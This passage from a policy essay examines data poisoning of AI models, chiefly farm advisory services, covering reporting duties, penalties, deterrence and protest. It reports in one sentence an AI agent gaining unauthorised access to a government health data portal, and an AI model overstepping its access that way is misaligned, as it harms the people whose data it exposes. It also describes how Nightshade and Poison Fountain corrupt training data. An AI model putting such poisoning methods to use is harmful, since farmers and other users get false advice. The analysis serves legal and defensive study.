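| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that control personal data | 72 hours | Applies if someone unlawfully alters farmers' personal data and this may put them at risk |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Organisations defined by CISA's rules | 72 hours | CISA's 2024 proposal included larger food and farm businesses |

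The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act could cover a ruined harvest, because serious incidents include serious harm to property, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and those reports might reveal an attack on the model behind a farm chatbot.

The Cyber Resilience Act is more useful for farm technology. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting. A hacker who takes over a supplier's soil probes would probably trigger this duty, but a registered user who uploads mislabelled photos might not, because the developer could argue that nobody had broken in.

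The American duty depends on a final rule from CISA, which the agency postponed from October 2025 to May 2026. The proposed rule would have exempted most small farm businesses, and the small software companies that serve them, unless they met other criteria.

All of these deadlines start when an organisation learns of the incident or should have recognised it. Poisoning can go unnoticed for more than a year, and a 72-hour deadline then does little for the farmers who followed the advice in the meantime. Reports go first to the authorities, so an advisory service still needs its own way to warn farmers.

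### Strict duties and small public projects

Supporters of strict duties point out that farmers can't inspect a model's training data, while one supplier can protect thousands of farms. If the supplier can disclaim liability, it bears little of the loss from an attack and has less reason to spend money preventing one. In a related argument, the preamble to the Product Liability Directive describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. It is not yet known whether the EU's AI duties improve security, because those for high-risk systems haven't begun to apply.

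Opponents reply that much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on the size of the project. If documentation, testing and legal advice cost $60,000 a year, a commercial app with 200,000 users spends 30 cents per user, while a regional service with 1,500 farmers spends $40 per farmer. The region might close its service, leaving farmers without advice, or replace it with a commercial chatbot whose training data it can't examine. EU legislators accepted part of this argument in 2026, when they acknowledged that the burden of the AI Act had been heavier than expected.

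The amendments let all small and medium-sized companies meet the quality management rules in a simpler way, an option the Act had reserved for the very smallest firms. They also let somewhat larger companies use the simpler documentation already available to small and medium-sized ones. A ministry isn't a company, and under the EU's definition a firm generally doesn't count as small or medium-sized if public bodies control 25% or more of it. A regional advisory service may therefore get less relief than a start-up that sells the same app.

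The cost objection matters less for most farm advice, because the high-risk duties don't apply and the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover damage to commercial crops. It matters more for systems that decide on public assistance. The Act helps somewhat there by requiring the original developer to cooperate when someone else turns its system into a high-risk one, unless the developer had clearly ruled out such a use. The 2026 amendments specify that this includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. A ministry that adapts a commercial system for drought aid could use this duty to ask how the developer protected its training data, which would cost less than investigating on its own.

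## How severe the penalties should be and whether they deter

The laws described so far define who can be penalized but leave judges much discretion over how severe the penalty is. A false leaf photo may come from a saboteur, a dishonest claimant, a protester or somebody testing the app's security. These people don't all deserve the same punishment, and a fair punishment may still not deter others.

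### Grading the offence

Intent is the main factor in how severe the penalty should be. Someone who wants a model to fail is more to blame than someone whose lie happens to end up in a training set. Knowing that the public relies on the system makes the act worse. Actual or likely harm to food, health or income should raise the penalty, as should personal gain and abuse of a trusted position. Prompt disclosure should lower it, because an operator who learns which records are false can delete them before the next training run.

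Existing laws use some of these factors. EU Directive 2013/40 requires member states to set maximum prison sentences of at least two years for ordinary attacks on data or systems, and at least five years if the attack causes serious damage or hits a critical infrastructure system. The UK's Computer Misuse Act sets a maximum of ten years for impairing data or programs. It rises to 14 years for unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage, such as disruption to the food supply, and to life if the act causes or seriously risks death, illness or injury.

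Actual harm is an unreliable measure of blame in poisoning cases. Twenty false photos can ruin a small model and leave a large one unaffected, and the person who uploads them rarely knows which will happen. It therefore makes sense to base punishment mainly on what the person intended and knew, and to use the damage to set compensation.

| Factor | Saboteur of a pest-warning system | Farmer who inflates an insurance claim | Activist who posts poisoned text | Security researcher |
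|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | To make warnings fail | To get money from the insurer | To make commercial models worse | To reveal a weakness |
| Knows the system serves the public | Yes | May not know that a model will use the claim | Usually has commercial chatbots in mind | Yes |
| Harm | Lost crops and income | Insurer's money, perhaps a worse model | Spread out and hard to trace | Small if the operator removes the records |
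| Gain | Sometimes | Yes | No | Perhaps a better reputation |
| Breach of trust | Yes, if an employee | Lies to the insurer | Usually none | Only if the test abuses special access |
| Disclosure | No | Rarely | May announce the campaign but not the records | Prompt |

Suppose a field officer with a grudge against the ministry labels 300 photos of fall armyworm, a caterpillar that destroys maize, as a harmless species. The regional warning system then issues no alert at the start of an outbreak. Almost every factor counts against him, and a prison term of several years would be reasonable. If a colleague found the photos in time, the sentence could be shorter, but he would still have shown that he was willing to let farmers lose their crops.

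A farmer who lost 30% of his crop and claims 60% has committed ordinary fraud. He should repay the money plus a penalty, and a large or repeated fraud may justify prison, as with the Colorado farmers who tampered with rain gauges. He probably never thought about the insurer's model, so any damage to it should affect what he pays towards repairs more than it affects his sentence.

A fine or an order to remove the text would usually be enough for the activist, unless she aimed the text at a public service. The researcher may deserve only a warning if she uploads ten false photos to a live app without permission and sends the operator a list of them the next day. Her conduct is much closer to the saboteur's if she instead says nothing for a year while farmers receive bad advice, or demands money for the list.

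### The deterrence calculation

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker analysed crime as a gamble that people take when they expect to come out ahead. If G is the gain, p the chance of punishment and F the size of the penalty in money, the gamble stops paying when

p × F ≥ G, or F ≥ G/p.

Suppose a grain trader can make $100,000 by feeding false yields to a harvest forecast and has a 2% chance of punishment. The penalty, including repayment of the $100,000, has to be $100,000 / 0.02, or $5 million, to cancel out the gain.

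Few people could pay such a sum. If the trader owns only $200,000, that is the most money he can lose, and his average loss is $4,000. The threat of prison can make up some of the difference. Courts also resist penalties far out of proportion to the offence, and the US Constitution prohibits excessive fines.

An offender can be punished only if the operator notices the false data, someone traces it to a person, and a court convicts. The table uses invented percentages to illustrate how logs and provenance records could change the chance of punishment.

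| Safeguards | Operator notices | Investigator traces the person | Court punishes | Overall chance | Penalty that cancels a $100,000 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous uploads, no logs | 20% | 20% | 50% | 2% | $5,000,000 |
| Verified accounts and logs | 20% | 80% | 50% | 8% | $1,250,000 |
| Accounts, logs and field visits | 40% | 80% | 50% | 16% | $625,000 |

In this example, accounts and logs do as much to deter the trader as making the penalty four times larger would.

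The formula also shows how large a discount for disclosure has to be. Suppose a contributor regrets sending false records and would face a $500,000 penalty if caught. At a 2% chance of punishment, staying silent costs an average of $10,000, so confessing makes financial sense only if the penalty for it is lower than that. At a 16% chance, staying silent costs an average of $80,000, so a smaller discount is enough.

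Becker's model assumes that people correctly estimate their chances of being caught and care mainly about money. Many offenders have little idea of those chances, and a saboteur with a grudge isn't acting mainly for money. Poisoning can also go unnoticed for more than a year, which makes the punishment seem remote.

### Certainty and severity in practice

Research on other crimes mostly supports putting the certainty of being caught ahead of the severity of the punishment. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that certainty deters much more effectively, and he found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences prevents enough crime to justify the cost. The economists David Lee and Justin McCrary studied young offenders in Florida, who face much longer sentences from the day they turn 18, and found that their offending fell only slightly at that age.

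More severe penalties can still have some deterrent effect. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for a third offence. They estimated that the law reduced arrests in this group by 17 to 20%. But a prison term that long would be hard to defend for poisoning a crop-yield model.

These studies concern street crime, and nobody appears to have studied people who poison data. Tax evasion may be a better comparison, since it also consists of planned lies in official records. In a Danish experiment published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues arranged thorough audits of about 20,000 taxpayers. People hid almost none of the income that employers or banks also reported to the tax office, but a substantial part of their self-reported income. Letters threatening an audit led recipients to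 declare more self-reported income. A ministry could expect a similar effect if it compared farmers' reported yields with mill receipts and told them so before they uploaded their data, though farm records are often harder to check than wages.

Better tracing also increases the risk of punishing innocent people. A log identifies an account, but someone else may have used it with a stolen password. Most of a detector's alarms can be false, and a real drought can look like fraud. If honest farmers think unusual data will get them accused, they may stop reporting the unusual events that are most needed in the model's training data. An alarm should therefore lead to a field visit, and a penalty should require independent evidence of deliberate falsification.

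### Artists and Nightshade

Some people who poison data believe they are defending their own rights. Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures so that image-generating models learn the wrong things from them. In *Nightshade* (2023), Shan, Ding and colleagues explain that a model may train on hundreds of millions of images, but very few of them concern any one subject. In a public collection of 600 million images, more than 92% of the subjects each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions. An attacker therefore only has to outweigh the few images that concern the targeted subject.

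The program slightly changes a picture of, say, a car. People still see a car, but the model's internal description of the picture moves towards that of a cow. In one test, 50 such pictures were enough to make a leading model very likely to draw cows when asked for cars. Poisoning 250 subjects with 100 pictures each also spoiled images of unrelated subjects. The researchers put the pictures into the training data themselves, so they did not show how many a company's collection program would pick up.

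Their main argument is that AI companies can copy artists' work without consent, because the companies can ignore requests not to and outsiders can't easily find out. In a University of Chicago podcast, Ben Zhao, one of the researchers, described an artist whose income fell sharply after her name became a suggested style on the image generator Midjourney. His colleague Heather Zheng called the program a "copyright enforcer" and said that models trained on ethically obtained data would be unaffected. According to MediaNama (2024), the developers want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data, not to break models. Artists downloaded the program 250,000 times in its first five days.

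The main objection is that Nightshade affects third parties. Shan and colleagues designed it to change the model for all its users, including people who never copied anyone's work. Zhao's answer, quoted in The Week's *Nightshade*, compares the program to putting hot sauce in your own lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge. The comparison leaves out the users, because the company that takes the work passes the effects on to them. A developer may also respect the artist's refusal and still collect a copy that a fan posted elsewhere.

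Supporters can reply that companies could protect their users by buying licences, and that a cow in place of a car is an obvious and mostly harmless error. That reply is fairly strong for pictures made for entertainment, so an artist who alters her own pictures on her own website has a good case for no penalty. She also doesn't enter anyone else's system, and human visitors still see the picture she made. The reply would fail if someone used the same technique on photos that train a disease app, because a farmer might not notice the error.

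Nightshade may not give lasting protection. Its developers warned that AI companies would probably find ways around it. A method called LightShed can detect Nightshade's changes to an image and remove them, according to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025). If a company then discards the picture, the artist has kept it out of training, but if the company trains on the cleaned version, she has lost her protection.

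### Poison Fountain and poisoning as protest

The Poison Fountain group, which launched in January 2026, has a broader aim. According to Futurism, it encourages people to trick companies' web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, into taking in data that sabotages AI models. A source told *The Register* that the group's members work for major American AI companies, but they are anonymous, so this is hard to check. The group regards machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and argues that regulation can't contain a technology that has already spread around the world.

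Academics at Monash University defend such protests on philosophical grounds in an article republished by Stuff (2026). They compare data poisoning with earlier sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls, and cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that civil disobedience could stabilise a constitutional system. They argue that poisoning may be justified, even where it is illegal, if governments let AI companies violate people's privacy, copyright or right to decent work.

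Rawls required civil disobedience to be public and expected protesters to accept the legal consequences, which makes it harder to count data poisoning as civil disobedience. Poisoning usually works only if nobody can find the poisoned records, and Poison Fountain's members don't give their names. A protester who published a list of her poisoned pages after a month would come closer to Rawls's definition, though developers could then remove those pages.

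The Monash academics themselves also warn that users trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms that the protesters want to prevent. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that the developers of large chatbots filter their data heavily, whereas hospitals, banks and government agencies often use narrower data with fewer checks. A campaign against the largest companies could therefore do the most damage to a regional health or farm service. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, doubts that such methods count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

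Some supporters try to limit the harm. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for internet forums, hides links to poisoned pages from ordinary visitors. By default, it also lists those pages in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, so only crawlers that ignore the file should collect the poison.

This precaution addresses the complaint that the add-on harms crawlers that obey robots.txt, but it doesn't protect the people who use the resulting models. A cooperative might download a model without knowing that its developer ignored robots.txt. Courts could treat the precaution as a reason for a lighter penalty, because it shows an effort to avoid indiscriminate harm. They could reasonably be stricter with someone who submits the same material to a hospital's data programme.

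### Free speech

Laws against false data can easily reach jokes and opinions. In June 2026, members of a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, which had 46,000 followers by August, posted that President Trump had died of rabies after a bite from the vice president. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary then told users who asked that Trump was dead. Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts, which gave the vice president's age as 205, clearly satirical.

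The summary tool probably read the posts through a web search, so this may not have been training data poisoning. The case still shows a difficulty for legislators, because people could recognise the joke but the software left it out. A law that punished people for such posts would make them responsible for how software misinterprets what they write. Robbie Ford, a Monash University researcher, also told AdNews that companies use similar methods, which they call marketing, to get chatbots to mention their brands.

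American law provides a possible limit for a poisoning offence. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that false statements lose First Amendment protection simply because they are false. Laws against fraud, perjury and lying to federal officials remain valid. A law on poisoning would be safest if it covered people who deceive an operator directly, for example by submitting invented measurements to a ministry as genuine. It should not cover people who publish falsehoods for anyone to read, unless another law, such as defamation law, already does.

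### Good-faith security research

Security researchers need some freedom to poison systems, because otherwise operators have to take a supplier's claims on trust. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue in a 2020 paper that broad terms of service deter the wrong people. They observe that ordinary users don't read the terms and determined attackers ignore them, while careful researchers may drop a test or keep its results to themselves. They call such terms a legalistic form of "security theater" that provides little protection.

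Researchers in the United States have some protection. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that academics would not commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by breaking websites' terms of service in a planned study of discrimination. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, which means testing for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm and using the findings mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't stop a system's operator from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it.

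A statutory exemption for researchers would be more reliable, but it needs conditions suited to poisoning. Unlike security research that only looks for flaws, testing a training set leaves false records in it. The exemption should therefore require researchers to use a private copy or get permission wherever possible. If neither is possible, they should add as few records as the test needs, keep a hash of each one, and give the operator the full list before the next training run. The exemption shouldn't cover live tests that could change the advice farmers receive about pesticide doses or disease outbreaks.

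### A new offence or existing laws

Supporters of a specific offence can point out that, in many countries, it is unclear whether a registered contributor who adds false records breaks any computer crime law. A clear offence would remove some of that doubt and help contributors understand what is prohibited.

Britain recently filled a comparable gap. English law already made it a crime to share intimate images of adults without their consent, but not to create them. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) reports that creating them, or asking someone to do so, became an offence on 6 February 2026. Data poisoning is harder to define than this offence, because the same false photo may be a mistake, a joke, a test or a crime.

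A loose definition of poisoning would also cover defensive measures that deliberately introduce false information. eDiscovery Today's *Data Poisoning* describes how some companies plant invented facts or unusual phrases in their own documents so that they can prove copying if these later appear in a model's answers.

Opponents can add that existing laws already cover the worst cases. Hackers who alter a database commit computer crimes, farmers who lie for money commit fraud, and traders who send false crop reports break American commodity law. A new offence would not help investigators trace an anonymous upload, so on the criminological evidence it might deter few people. It could also tempt governments to prosecute critics who publish unwelcome crop figures.

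Recent proposals focus on other problems. Malaysia is drafting a Cyber Crime Bill with provisions on AI, but its digital minister's examples were identity theft and malicious deepfakes, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI Governance Bill to be tabled in Parliament this year* (2026). The News International's *Australia promises changes to criminal law with AI addition* reports that Australia's prime minister promised to consider criminal law reform after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government health data portal. That reform concerns the conduct of AI companies, not people who poison their data.

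A narrow offence is easier to justify than a broad one. It could cover anyone who knowingly submits false records to a data programme that they know supports a public service, and who either intends the service to give false results or recklessly ignores the risk that it will. It would exclude statements published to the general public, authorised tests and hidden markers in a person's own work. The fungicide dealer who uploads photos of healthy leaves labelled "common rust" would be guilty if the app were a public service, but the garlic-spray seller who publishes a false web page would not. Countries such as the UK, whose laws already punish adding unreliable data, have less need of this offence.

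### Other sanctions

Restitution fits most cases because it repairs part of the damage. A court could order the poisoner to pay for field visits, retraining the model and the harvests that farmers lost. A hundred farmers who had followed the no-nitrogen advice would be owed $2.24 million in total, which few individuals could pay. Restitution therefore works best against companies and people with insurance or property.

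Operators can also exclude dishonest contributors. US law allows the government to bar farmers from federal crop insurance for up to five years if they deliberately give false information. A public advisory service would do better to refuse a person's data than to refuse them advice, because their crops can still catch and spread disease. The ban should have an end date and a right of appeal, particularly where several family members share an account.

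Professional discipline can be faster than a court case. An agronomist could lose a licence, a field officer could lose a job, and a university can withdraw a degree or a paper based on falsified plots. ByteDance dismissed its intern three months before it sued him. Acting quickly also makes mistakes more likely, so the employer should show the accused person the logs and let them respond before it decides.

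These measures do little against a foreign government. Its agents may work through hired companies and stolen accounts, and their own country won't hand them over. Even an enormous penalty does little to deter them if the chance of punishment is close to zero. In 2018 the United States charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers over the hacking of the Democratic Party, and none has stood trial.

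Governments can respond to poisoning by other states with diplomatic protests, expulsions and economic sanctions. In July 2020 the EU imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks, freezing the assets of six people and three organisations from Russia, China and North Korea and banning the people from travelling to the EU. Such measures need convincing evidence of who was responsible, which is hard to obtain when the attack consists of a few hundred plausible records. eDiscovery Today notes that some commentators want the US military to poison adversaries' AI systems. A government that did so would find it harder to condemn others for the same conduct. Signed data, contributor limits and tested backups offer more protection against state attackers than the threat of punishment, because they reduce what an attack can achieve.
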